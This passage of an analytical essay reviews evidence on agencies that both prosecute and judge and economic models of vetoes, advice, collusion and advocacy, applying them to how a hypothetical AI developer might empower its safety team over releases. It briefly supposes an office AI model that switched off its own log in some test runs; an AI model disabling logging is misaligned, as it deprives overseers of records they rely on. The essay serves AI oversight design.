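| 1938–41 | The board | 51 | 12% | 37% |
| 1943–47 | Mostly regional directors | 89 | 24% | 45% |
| 1949–69 | An independent General Counsel | 482 | 18% | 40% |

Dismissals rose after the first, partial split and fell after the complete one. Since the first period contains only six complete dismissals, a few cases could account for the rise. Posner found a different pattern in the board's annual reports, which also cover dismissals that nobody appealed. There the dismissal rate was 16 per cent before the first split, 13 per cent after it and 23 per cent in the five years after the second. He suspected that the last increase occurred because the board was handling many more contested cases with fewer resources for each, and an agency that spends less on a case is more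 likely to lose it.

The FTC, which never separated the two roles, had almost the same record as the board. It completely dismissed 21 per cent of contested cases in the earlier years and 19 per cent in the later ones, while the board dismissed 19 and 18 per cent. Posner also compared the FTC's antitrust cases with those that the Department of Justice took to ordinary courts, where prosecutor and judge are entirely separate. The courts dismissed 39 per cent and the FTC 38 per cent. He put little weight on this comparison, because different agencies bring different cases.

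Posner called his results "hardly definitive", but thought they suggested that letting one agency both prosecute and judge does not bias its judgments. Three years earlier, in a remark Ohlhausen quotes, he had written that ordinary people could not be expected to judge impartially the cases they had started. He thought the labour board's two functions were separated for political reasons, because employers had organised against the board far more effectively than against the FTC, and separation made the board's work harder.

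### Commissioners who judge their own accusations

Comparing decisions within one agency avoids some of the problems of comparing different kinds of case. Because the FTC's membership changes, commissioners sometimes judge accusations they approved and sometimes judge accusations their predecessors approved. In 223 decisions that Posner examined, the FTC dismissed 20 per cent of cases when at least three of the commissioners in the deciding majority had been in office at the time of the accusation, and 26 per cent when fewer had. The difference is consistent with Elman's view, but chance could explain it.

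Coate and Kleit (1995), in *The Political Economy of Federal Trade Commission Administrative Decision Making*, ran a more careful test on 70 merger cases that the FTC decided between 1956 and 1992. For each case, they counted the commissioners who had both served when the agency issued the complaint and voted on the final decision. They predicted that a higher count would help the agency win, because commissioners would not want to admit a mistake. They controlled for the strength of each case using market concentration, how hard it was for new firms to enter, and whether the merging firms competed directly. The number of commissioners in both roles still affected the result, as did their political party. The published version, *Does it matter that the prosecutor is also the judge?* (Coate and Kleit, 1998), reached the same conclusion.

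This is the best evidence that commitment to one's own case changes decisions, because the comparison accounts for how strong the cases were. But it covers only 70 cases over 36 years, all about mergers.

Ohlhausen's larger count, which covers 145 FTC cases of all kinds that ended between 1977 and 2016, points the other way. The FTC dismissed 33 per cent of cases when the majority that approved the accusation was still in place, and 27 per cent when the majority had changed. However, her figures do not adjust for the strength of the case, and they include dismissals that had nothing to do with the evidence. If the law changes soon after an accusation, for example, the commissioners who made it are usually still there to drop it.

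According to Ohlhausen's data, the FTC dismissed 36 per cent of its cases between 1987 and 1996. In the decade before she wrote, it found against the company in 11 of 12 cases and dropped the other because the law had changed. Joshua Wright, another former commissioner, wrote in 2016 that the FTC had "ruled for itself in 100 percent of its cases" for three decades, but her data do not support that claim for the agency's work as a whole.

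She suggests that the FTC had learned to choose better cases. Appeals courts upheld all of the rulings against companies that they reviewed after 2007, compared with half in 1987–96. Her argument is reasonable, although courts defer to the agency's findings of fact. Cases had also become quicker, and in that last decade the same majority of commissioners brought and decided 90 per cent of them. The years with the fewest dismissals were therefore also the years when commissioners most often judged their own accusations. Twelve cases are too few to tell whether dismissals fell because the FTC chose better cases or because commissioners were judging their own accusations.

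### The SEC's choice of judge

The SEC looked like a better test, because it could take some cases either to a federal court or to its own judges. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 widened the choice by letting the agency seek fines in-house from anyone, not only firms and people registered with it. In 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had won 90 per cent of its in-house trials in one year and 100 per cent in the next, but only 75 and 63 per cent in court. Judges and members of Congress repeated the figures as evidence of bias.

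Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, checked the newspaper's figures against every enforcement action from fiscal years 2007 to 2015, which involved 10,967 defendants. The SEC won 88 per cent of the contested cases decided in court and 90 per cent of those decided by its own judges. The newspaper had left out cases that courts decided by summary judgment, without a trial, and the SEC usually won those. The two forums also heard different kinds of cases. The SEC lost more than 40 per cent of its contested insider-trading cases, nearly all of which it took to court.

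Velikonja then allowed for the subject of the case, whether the defendant was a firm or a person, and any related criminal proceedings. The odds of an SEC win were 1.25 times as high in-house as in court, a difference that could be due to chance. When she added cases that the SEC had dropped because they were weak, the ratio rose to 2.2 and became statistically significant. But she did not know why the agency had dropped about twenty of the cases she counted as SEC defeats, and without those the result was no longer significant. *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs*, in which Zaring reviewed five years of opinions by the agency's judges, also found no bias.

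### Why win rates mislead

Velikonja concluded that win rates cannot show whether the choice of judge makes a difference. If the SEC's own judges favour it and the SEC, knowing this, sends them its weaker cases, the two effects could cancel out and leave equal win rates. Choi and Pritchard, in *The SEC's Shift to Administrative Proceedings*, found that weaker cases did move to the SEC's own judges after 2010. If that held for all defendants, Velikonja's 88 and 90 per cent would be a sign of bias. But their sample was non-financial public companies, and public companies account for only about 4 per cent of the SEC's enforcement actions.

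Settlements distort the figures further. The SEC and the defendant had already settled about 40 per cent of the cases in Velikonja's period before the agency filed them, and they settled another 35 per cent later. Posner's model shows which cases are left for a judge. If both sides have the same amount at stake, they go to trial only when

(agency's estimate of its chance − defendant's estimate of that chance) × amount at stake > what both sides would save by settling.

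In his worked example, a case goes to trial when the agency puts its chance of winning at 87 per cent and the defendant puts it at 51. It settles when the agency's estimate is 43 per cent and the defendant's is 28. Because disagreement about the likely result sends cases to trial, the cases that judges see are an unrepresentative sample.

An agency's win rate depends partly on which cases reach the judge. Suppose an agency has 100 cases. In 80 the defendant is plainly guilty, and the other 20 could go either way. If the 80 settle, a fair judge hears only the 20 and the agency wins about half. If the agency instead drops the 20 and the 80 defendants fight, the same judge rules for the agency nearly every time. A high win rate also doesn't show whether an agency separates its prosecutors from its judges. The Federalist Society's *What Do the NLRB's Administrative Law Judges' Decisions Tell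 Us* counted 62 complaints against employers that came before the labour board in one recent year. The board dismissed only 10 per cent, although an independent General Counsel had brought them all.

The choice of judge can also affect settlements, which win rates don't measure. Helland and Vojta (2023), in *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage*, compared cases that the 2010 law was likely to move in-house with cases it was unlikely to move, before and after the change. They estimated that the law made defendants 30 percentage points more likely to settle and 24 points less likely to pay a monetary penalty. Defendants may have feared the SEC's judges, or the agency may have offered milder terms to finish cases quickly.

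Outsiders can also try to influence the choice of forum. Xin Zheng, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A Tale of Two Enforcement Venues* (2020), measured political connections by counting meetings between the SEC's chair and the members of Congress who represented each defendant. Each extra meeting was associated with a 14 per cent rise in the probability that the SEC would use its own, less visible proceedings. Among defendants whose cases stayed in-house, each extra meeting was also associated with an 8.6 per cent lower penalty. Zheng warns that the link with penalties may not be causal. Still, the pattern is consistent with capture, and it involves the official who picks the forum rather than the judge.

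The same distortions would affect a count of how often an AI developer's executives follow their safety team. At Merrow, a safety team would have a perfect record if it objected only when it was sure to win, or if it gave way in private before every meeting. A team that fought hard over doubtful models would lose more often and might prevent more harm.

### A separate judge for workplace safety

In 1970 Congress completely separated prosecuting from judging in workplace safety. The Secretary of Labor, through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, writes the rules, inspects workplaces and issues citations. An employer who objects to a citation goes to the separate Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, whose three members only decide cases. Mintz's *Administrative Separation of Functions* traces the arrangement to a long argument in Congress over how to organise the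 new agency.

Complete separation raised the question of which body should have the last word on what an unclear rule means. In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Secretary had cited a steel company for giving some workers loose-fitting respirators, which exposed them to coke oven fumes. The Review Commission read the rule differently and threw out the citation. The Supreme Court held that judges should defer to the Secretary's reading if it is reasonable. The Court reasoned that the Secretary wrote the rules and sees problems at workplaces of every kind, whereas the Review Commission sees only the citations that employers contest.

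An AI developer that asked a board committee to rule on releases would have the same problem. A committee that hears four disputes a year will know less than the safety team about what a threshold such as "critical" was meant to cover. The company could follow *Martin* and let the safety team interpret the thresholds while the committee judges whether a particular model has crossed them. That would give the safety team considerable power, and the product team would no doubt complain that its opponent was deciding what the rules meant.

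A separate tribunal also depends on others to fill its vacancies. The Review Commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and could not decide cases for more than two years. Its members may also be easier to fire than before, because the Supreme Court has overruled the older precedent that protected commissioners. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter* notes that this precedent had been extended just once, to a body that only judges cases.

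### Devil's advocates at the European Commission

The European Commission kept both roles in competition cases and added internal checks. Its officials investigate companies and draft the accusations, and the commissioners decide, with no independent judge until a company appeals to the EU's courts. In 2002 those courts overturned three of the Commission's merger bans within five months and found serious faults in its evidence and economic reasoning. The Commission responded by appointing a chief competition economist and setting up panels of experienced officials, usually called devil's advocate panels, to challenge important cases internally.

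Panel members come from outside the team that built the case. They read the file, question the team and look for weak evidence or faulty reasoning, then report internally before the Commission takes the case further. The team can then strengthen, narrow or drop the case.

Unlike adversarial advocates, who argue before a neutral decider, the panels report to the officials in charge of the case, who can reject the criticism. The company under investigation does not see what the panel wrote. Because this work is confidential, outsiders cannot count how many bad cases the panels stopped, and cases stopped early would not appear in a win rate.

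An AI developer could copy the arrangement in a week by asking staff from another project to attack the product team's safety case. These reviewers would know the technology and have no stake in that launch. But they would have to keep working with the people they had criticised, who might assess the reviewers' own model next. The immigration inspectors in *Wong Yang Sung* were in a similar position because they judged one another's cases.

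## Formal models of vetoes and advice

Economists have studied vetoes and advice with formal models since the 1980s. They assume what each person knows and wants, then work out what each will decide. This lets them separate the effect of a rule from the choice of cases, which nobody could do with win rates. But the results apply only where the assumptions are true.

### One approval or two

Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) compares two ways of approving projects. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one reviewer approves it. In a hierarchy, every reviewer must approve it. All reviewers make mistakes, and the structure affects which mistakes get through. If a single reviewer approves projects, giving a safety team a veto creates a hierarchy of two reviewers.

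Suppose a company considers 100 releases, of which 10 are unsafe. An executive working alone catches 70 per cent of the unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the safe ones. The company therefore releases 3 unsafe models and blocks 9 safe ones.

Now suppose that a safety team has a veto, that it is as accurate as the executive, and that its errors are independent of his. A model gets out only if both approve it, so 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of unsafe models and 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of safe models get out.

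| Rule for release | Unsafe models released, out of 10 | Safe models blocked, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| The executive decides alone | 3 | 9 |
| Either reviewer can approve | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Both must approve (veto) | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| Any two of three reviewers can approve | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The veto prevents 2.1 false approvals and adds 8.1 false blocks. It is worth having if

cost of a false approval ÷ cost of a false block > (90 × 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (10 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 8.1 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 3.9

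This threshold rises steeply when danger is rare. If 1 release in 100 is unsafe, a false approval has to do about 42 times as much damage as a false block. A catastrophe could easily do that much more damage than a six-week delay, but the company would bear all the damage from the delay and only part of the damage from the catastrophe. If a false approval does 100 times the damage of a false block and the company bears 2 per cent of that damage, the ratio is 100 for the public and 2 for the company, so the veto in the original example would benefit the public and harm the company.

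The veto may also make the team unpopular. It stops 10.2 releases that the executive wanted, and only 2.1 of those models are unsafe. An executive who sees about four mistaken objections for every correct one may well conclude that the team is obstructive, even if the veto does more good than harm.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees that require different levels of agreement. The last row of the table shows the error rates when a third reviewer of the same accuracy is added and any two can approve a release. Both rates are lower than the executive's alone, because two reviewers can outvote a third who wrongly approves or wrongly blocks a model. The two-person veto still releases fewer unsafe models, but it is better than majority rule only if a false approval does more than about 11.6 times as much harm as a false block.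 Committees take more staff time, though, and a company may struggle to find three people whose errors are independent.

### Shared mistakes and deference

If the safety team and the executive make exactly the same mistakes, the veto changes nothing, and the company still releases 3 unsafe models and blocks 9 safe ones. The result is worse if both rely on a test that misses the same dangers but their false alarms are independent. The company then still releases 3 unsafe models but blocks 17.1 safe ones. A safety team with a veto therefore needs its own ways of finding danger.

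A simple way to represent capture is as deference, where the team approves whatever the executive approves. If it defers in a share *d* of all cases, regardless of what is at stake, then

unsafe models released = 0.9 + 2.1*d*

safe models blocked = 17.1 − 8.1*d*

A team that defers in 40 per cent of cases releases about 1.7 unsafe models and blocks 13.9 safe ones. Deferring reduces the veto's benefit and its downside by the same 40 per cent, so the threshold stays at 3.9.

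But a captured team is more likely to give way when a launch is very important to the company. Suppose that 20 of the 100 releases have a high commercial stake and that, because they involve the most capable models, they include 6 of the 10 unsafe ones. The team defers on all 20 and judges the other 80 independently. The company now releases 2.2 unsafe models and blocks 15.8 safe ones. Compared with a fully independent team's veto, this veto prevents 60 per cent fewer unsafe releases but adds only 16 per cent fewer blocks on safe models, and the threshold rises from 3.9 to 8.1. If the team had instead deferred in a random 20 per cent of cases, the company would have done better on both measures, releasing 1.3 unsafe models and blocking 15.5 safe ones.

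This result depends on high-stakes releases being more dangerous. If they were not, the two kinds of deference would produce the same number of errors, although an unsafe model with many users would probably still do more harm. Selective deference is also hard to detect. The team in this example still issues three-quarters of the vetoes an independent team would, so a board that only counted vetoes would think the team was doing its job.

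### Why biased advice loses detail

Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen point out in *Accept or Reject?* (2014) that Sah and Stiglitz did not consider how experts change their reports to suit the structure they work in. This matters most for advisers, who can influence a decision only through what the decision-maker believes.

The standard theory of cheap talk comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In cheap talk, an informed sender gives a message that the receiver cannot verify, and sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither person could gain by changing only their own behaviour. In every equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender divides the possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford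 and Sobel (1982)* (2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

The usual example is the uniform-quadratic case. Let a model's risk *m* be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The decider chooses a level of precaution *y* and wants it to equal *m*. The adviser is more cautious and wants *y* to equal *m* + *b*, where *b* measures how far apart their aims are. Each loses the square of the distance between *y* and the level they want:

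decider's loss = (*y* − *m*)²

adviser's loss = (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

Let *b* be 0.1. If the decider believed any number he heard, a safety team that found a risk of 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the precautions it wanted. The decider would expect this and mark the number down, so the team would exaggerate further, and exact numbers would stop being believable.

Two vague messages can still be credible. The team reports "low" when the risk is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The decider knows only the interval, so he chooses its midpoint, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the risk is exactly 0.3, the team wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. It prefers 0.15 when the risk is lower and 0.65 when the risk is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

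In general, each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, and *N* intervals fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. If *b* falls to 0.05, the team can send three messages, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the team can send only one message, so its advice conveys nothing.

With a cautious adviser, the longest interval covers the highest risks, so the decider learns least about the most dangerous models. When *b* is 0.1, for example, the team gives the same warning about a risk of 0.35 as about a risk of 0.95.

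The theory applies only to claims that the decider cannot check. When Merrow's safety team reports that the office model switched off its log in 4 of 600 runs, the chief executive can check the records, but not the team's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that the behaviour is real. The theory also covers only one adviser, while other formal models include two opposed advisers.

### Delegating, vetoing and advising

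A decider who gets vague advice could let the adviser choose instead. If *b* is 0.1, the adviser always takes 0.1 too much precaution from the decider's point of view, so the decider's average loss is 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 0.031 under the two-message equilibrium and 0.083 with no information. In this model, the decider does better by delegating as long as *b* is below about 0.29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that delegation is better for the decider than communication unless the conflict of aims is large compared with the decider's uncertainty.

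Dessein also found that a boss who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. Applied to an AI developer, this result supports letting the safety team set the precautions without a less informed executive being able to block its choice. It doesn't count against giving the safety team a veto, because in Dessein's model the veto belongs to the boss, who knows less.

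Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached a different result with the same division of power. An informed agent proposes a project, and a less informed boss can refuse it. The veto beats delegation if it makes the agent drop poor projects that he would otherwise carry out and if such projects are common enough. This holds however far apart their aims are, within the range the model allows. A product team that needs approval from a less informed safety team is in a similar position to Marino's agent. If Merrow's product team expected a refusal, it might abandon a weak release before anyone reviewed it, so a veto can prevent harm even if it is never used.

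A veto also gives the people under review a reason to hide problems. *Decision processes, agency problems, and information* (Marino and Matsusaka, 2005) studies how companies approve spending. When the boss delegates the decision to a subordinate, the company approves too many projects. When she keeps the right to reject projects, the subordinate distorts what he tells her about their quality. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) considers agents who want the same decision whatever the facts, such as financial advisers who recommend the product with the highest commission. Such an agent's choice from a range of options reveals nothing about what he knows. A product manager whose bonus depends on launching would have much the same incentive.

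The holder of a veto can also bargain with it. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, by Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, summarises a 1989 model by Matthews in which the veto-holder speaks before the other side makes a proposal. The proposer compromises if the veto-holder threatens a veto, and otherwise asks for everything he wants. At Merrow, the threat might turn a full launch into a trial with fifty customers.

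Sometimes the only choice is whether to release. Garfagnini and colleagues modelled this kind of decision. If the decider has no information of her own and the adviser's bias is small, advice and delegation produce the same result, because she follows the recommendation. If she also has some information, she does better with advice than with either delegation or a rule requiring both to approve, because she can overrule the adviser when her own evidence is very strong.

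Their adviser leans towards approval, as a loan officer might, whereas a safety team usually leans against it, but their equations can also cover a cautious adviser. Suppose half of all models are safe. The executive and the safety team each see an independent, imperfect score *s* between 0 and 1. The chance of a given score is proportional to *s* for a safe model and to 1 − *s* for an unsafe one. The executive thinks a false approval and a false block are equally bad, while the team thinks a false approval is twice as bad. As an adviser, the team can only recommend release or refusal.

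| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The executive decides alone | 25% | 25% |
| The safety team advises | 18% | 23% |
| The safety team has a veto | 12% | 35% |

Advice reduces both false approvals and false blocks compared with the executive deciding alone. The veto reduces false approvals further but blocks many more safe models. It is better than advice if a false approval is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a false block. The executive, who thinks the two errors are equally bad, would prefer advice, while the team, which thinks a false approval is twice as bad, would prefer the veto. The case for a veto in this example therefore depends on whose weighting is right. If the executive gives too little weight to public harm, an arrangement that serves his aims better is not necessarily safer.

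The veto also makes the executive less careful. Working alone, he releases models that score above 0.5. If he knows that the safety team must also approve, he lowers his threshold to 0.22. Sah and Stiglitz's calculation leaves out this effect, so the figure of 0.9 unsafe releases is probably too low for a company where each reviewer relies on the other.

### Formal and real authority

A safety team might have a veto but know too little to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little will often accept a better-informed subordinate's proposal for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

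In their model, the boss learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss gains *B* from her favourite project and, on average, a fraction α of that from the subordinate's favourite. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The first part covers the cases where she knows enough to choose, and the second covers those where she approves the subordinate's choice. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, she makes her own choice in 20 per cent of cases and accepts the subordinate's in 64 per cent. In the other 16 per cent, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

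Access to tests and records can matter more than the right to approve releases. Suppose the boss is a safety team with a veto, and the subordinate is a product team that controls the logs. The safety team approves every release, but the product team effectively decides most of them. Conversely, an executive without time to check the evidence may follow a well-informed safety adviser nearly every time.

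Formal authority affects how hard people look for information. Let *b* now be what the subordinate gains from his own favourite project, and β the fraction of *b* that he gets from the boss's favourite. Finding out the facts is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him if the boss decides and (1 − β*E*)*b* if he decides himself. With *E* and β both at 0.5, these values are 0.5*b* and 0.75*b*. A safety team that expects executives to overrule it therefore has less reason to investigate. Giving the team the final decision would increase its effort, but the executives would lose control when both sides know the facts and disagree.

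Who has the final say also affects what people share. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate helps the boss become better informed only if β is greater than *e*. If Merrow's engineers know the facts 80 per cent of the time (*e* = 0.8) and would get half of what they want when the safety team chooses (β = 0.5), they do better by keeping quiet. Engineers with the final say would have nothing to fear from a better-informed safety team, so they would share more if sharing took little effort. Giving the safety team a veto could therefore deprive it of the information it needs to use the veto well. The obvious remedy is to let the team read the logs and run its own tests without asking.

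Deadlines and overwork also shift real authority to whoever prepares the documents. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A safety team that first sees a safety case ten days before launch has the same problem.

Their model also suggests that if overriding a decision is difficult, the boss will do it only when she has enough to gain to justify the difficulty. A company could make overrides difficult by requiring a unanimous board vote. The safety team would then win most minor disputes, but executives would still try to override it on the most valuable launches, so the protection would be weakest there, as with selective deference.

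### What a favour must be worth

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind a well-known 1986 article, analysed collusion between a supervisor and a worker. An owner hires the supervisor to find out what the worker is doing, but the two can secretly agree to hide bad news and share the gain. In the extreme case where the owner has no other information about the quality of the work, the supervisor is useless and the owner would not hire one.

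*Lecture 4. Supervision, Collusion and Delegation*, a set of university lecture notes, calculates the price of a bribe. A job costs the worker either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The owner cannot see the cost, so she pays 1 to ensure the job gets done, and a worker with a cost of 0 keeps the whole payment. With probability *p*, a supervisor finds proof that the cost is 0. He can hide the proof but cannot forge it.

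The worker would spend up to 1 to keep the proof hidden. But a secret favour that costs the worker *T* is worth only *kT* to the supervisor, where *k* is less than 1. The worker's best favour is therefore worth *k* to the supervisor, and the owner can outbid it by paying the supervisor *k* for the proof. Since the cost is 0 half the time, the owner's expected payment is *pk*/2. If the supervisor can pay the owner that amount in advance for the job, preventing collusion costs the owner nothing.

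Suppose the product team at Merrow stands to gain $1 million in bonuses from a launch. It can offer the head of safety a better job later, which is worth 30 cents to her for every dollar it costs the team. The team would spend at most $1 million on this favour, making it worth up to $300,000 to her, so the board must pay her at least that much for proof of danger. If she finds proof in one launch out of ten, the reward costs an average of $30,000 per launch. The board could cut her fixed salary by that amount, leaving her average pay unchanged.

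Paying for proof works badly when the evidence is a matter of judgement. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) studied the monitoring of a worker's effort and found that collusion adds no cost if the supervisor's report is "hard" information. A log file might count as hard information, but an opinion that the model probably disabled its log on purpose would not, and a bonus for such opinions would encourage false alarms.

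The head of safety could also accept a favour for skipping a test. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. A supervisor who skips a test has no proof to hide, so the reward must also make running the test worthwhile for her. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the owner can ignore this problem when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

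Tirole thought most favours would not involve money, because bribes leave evidence. Defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. Foremen who cover for their workers get a quieter workshop. Tirole expected long relationships to make such bargains easier to keep, and suggested moving supervisors regularly, using outside auditors and replacing discretion with fixed rules. An AI developer that rotated its safety reviewers would lose some of their expertise. A fixed rule, such as an automatic pause when a test finds that a model has a dangerous capability, leaves less to bargain over but makes it more tempting to influence the test.

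All these remedies depend on the owner wanting to know the truth. A board that also profits from the launch may not want to outbid the product team. The public would then be in the position of Tirole's owner, but would have no control over anyone's pay.

### Who gets the job

The power attached to a post can also influence who gets it. In the 100-release example, an independent veto-holder stops 10.2 releases that the executive wants, while an adviser stops only those on which the executive changes his mind. A company has more to lose from a strict veto-holder than from a strict adviser, so it has more reason to give the veto to someone compliant.

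That could make a veto worse than advice. If the company appoints a veto-holder who defers in 60 per cent of cases, it releases 2.2 unsafe models and blocks 12.2 safe ones. Suppose it instead appoints an independent adviser who persuades the executive in 60 per cent of cases when her objection is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong. It then releases 1.7 unsafe models and blocks 10.6 safe ones. The company makes fewer errors of both kinds with the adviser because the executive can partly tell a good objection from a bad one.

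But management usually chooses the advisers too, as it does at OpenAI. It also has some reason to avoid strict advisers, because a written warning can embarrass the company after an accident and an agreeable adviser's approval can protect it from blame.

To compare the two posts fairly, let the adviser defer in a share *a* of cases and let the executive accept a share *r* of the remaining objections, whether or not they are right. The adviser then stops *r*(1 − *a*) of the releases that an independent veto-holder would stop. A veto-holder who defers in a share *d* of cases stops 1 − *d* of them, so the veto is stronger if

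1 − *d* > *r*(1 − *a*)

If the adviser defers in 20 per cent of cases and the executive accepts half of the remaining objections, the right-hand side is 0.4. The veto-holder would then have to defer in more than 60 per cent of cases for the veto to be weaker than the advice. The appointment argument therefore holds only if the people chosen differ greatly in how often they defer, or if the executive is good at recognising sound objections. Researchers have measured the effects of vetoes in bank lending, but nobody has measured this difference in deference at AI developers.

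Changing who appoints the head of safety might help more than changing the power of the post. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are more centralised. If a chief executive alone chooses the head of safety, much depends on one person's judgement and motives. Outside directors could control appointment and dismissal instead, provided they knew enough to recognise a good candidate and did not rely on the chief executive for the shortlist.

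## Formal models of advocates before a decider

Most models of vetoes and advice have a single reviewer. Economists have also modelled when a decider learns more from two opposed advocates than from one balanced adviser. They compare how hard advocates and advisers search for evidence and how much of it they reveal.

### Why two partisans can cost less than one investigator

In *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), a decider has to hire people to find evidence but cannot write a contract that rewards the evidence itself, because nobody can describe a good discovery in advance or prove afterwards how hard someone looked for it. Their pay therefore depends on the decision, which everyone can see. Few heads of safety earn a bonus for stopping a launch, but winning an argument may improve their reputation or budget, which creates a similar incentive.

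Suppose Merrow can launch its office model fully, stop work on it, or run a trial with fifty customers. One search looks for evidence for launching, and another looks for evidence for stopping. Each search takes effort *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, independently of the other. Nobody can forge or hide evidence, and pay cannot fall below zero. The decider launches if she has only the evidence for launching, stops if she has only the evidence for stopping, and runs the trial if she has both or neither.

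Let a single investigator earn *w* after a launch or a stop and nothing after a trial, since paying for the trial would reward him for doing nothing. If he makes one search, he earns *w* with probability *x*. If he makes both, he earns it only when exactly one succeeds, which has probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). He will therefore make the second search only if

2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* ≥ *xw* − *K*, which means *w* ≥ *K* ÷ [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

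The second search can win him the prize if the first has failed, but it can lose him the prize if the first has succeeded, because two opposite findings cancel out. Once *x* reaches 0.5, he won't search on both sides, however large the prize is.

Now let two advocates each search on one side and earn a prize only if the decider takes that side. An advocate wins when her search succeeds and her opponent's fails, so she needs

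*x*(1 − *x*)*w* ≥ *K*, which means *w* ≥ *K* ÷ [*x*(1 − *x*)]

With the smallest sufficient prize, her average pay is exactly *K*, the cost of her effort.

| Chance that a search succeeds | Average pay of one investigator | Average pay of two advocates together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25*K* | 2*K* |
| 30% | 3.5*K* | 2*K* |
| 40% | 6*K* | 2*K* |
| 50% or more | No prize is enough | 2*K* |

In this example, the advantage disappears if the company can reward evidence directly. It could then pay *K* ÷ *x* for each piece, and one investigator would be as good as two advocates. Merrow might partly do this by giving staff credit for every failure that others can reproduce. But *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the theory to contracts that depend on information as well as decisions, still concludes that partisans are cheaper than impartial agents.

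Many release decisions have only two outcomes, release or block, which worsens a single investigator's incentives. If he earns more after a release, evidence of danger can only reduce his pay, so he has no financial reason to look for it. Product teams often already have these incentives.

Dewatripont and Tirole also considered investigators who can hide evidence. A lone investigator who finds evidence on both sides will hide one piece, because showing both would earn him nothing. Being able to do this makes him more willing to search, but the decider may then launch or stop a model when the full evidence supported a trial. With *x* at 30 per cent, about 18 per cent of the launches and stops would be mistakes of this kind. Advocates tend to cause the opposite mistake. For example, Merrow's product team might come across a sign of danger and hide it. If it has no good evidence for launching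 and the safety team has found nothing, the decider runs a trial when she should have stopped the model.

The order of the searches also affects the cost. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) gives both advocates two periods to search. If one side finds evidence early, the other can no longer win outright, so it will keep searching only if it is also rewarded for bringing the decision back to the trial. But an advocate might collect that reward without doing any work. In an example where a search succeeds 30 per cent of the time in the first period and 21 per cent in the second, each advocate earns about 3*K* more than her effort costs. If the advocates take turns, the decider can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first has found, and the excess falls to 0.4*K*. Taking turns makes the decision slower or leaves less time for each search. This arrangement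 suits a company that will not release a model without a safety case, because nobody has to write a risk case until the product team has made its safety case.

### Advisers who disagree

People also search because they think someone else is wrong. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decider but starts with a different estimate of the facts. Let *μ* be the gap between their estimates and *ρ* the weight, between 0 and 1, that both would give to new evidence. If everyone can see what the adviser finds, his gain from finding something is

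reduction in uncertainty + *μ*² − [(1 − *ρ*)*μ*]²

Before searching for evidence, the adviser thinks the decision will be wrong by *μ*. New evidence narrows the disagreement to (1 − *ρ*)*μ*, and he expects it to move the decider towards his view. Suppose *ρ* is 0.5 and the reduction in uncertainty is worth 0.5. An adviser who agrees with the decider then gains 0.5 from finding evidence, while one whose estimate differs by 1 gains 1.25, so the adviser who disagrees will search harder.

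An adviser has another reason to investigate if only he sees the result. When a cautious safety team reports that it found nothing, the decider may suspect that it is hiding reassuring evidence. That suspicion makes her lean further towards release, so the team needs hard evidence to avoid it.

The suspicion has some basis, because an adviser who disagrees also shares less. In Che and Kartik's model, a cautious team withholds moderately reassuring results because they would make the decider less cautious than the team thinks wise. It reveals very reassuring results because they change its own mind too. Still, the decider in their model does better with an adviser who disagrees at least slightly than with one who fully agrees. The benefit is smaller when the adviser differs only in what he wants. A safety officer who believes the AI model is dangerous has reason to expect that the evidence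 will support her, but one who merely dislikes risk more than the chief executive does has no such reason.

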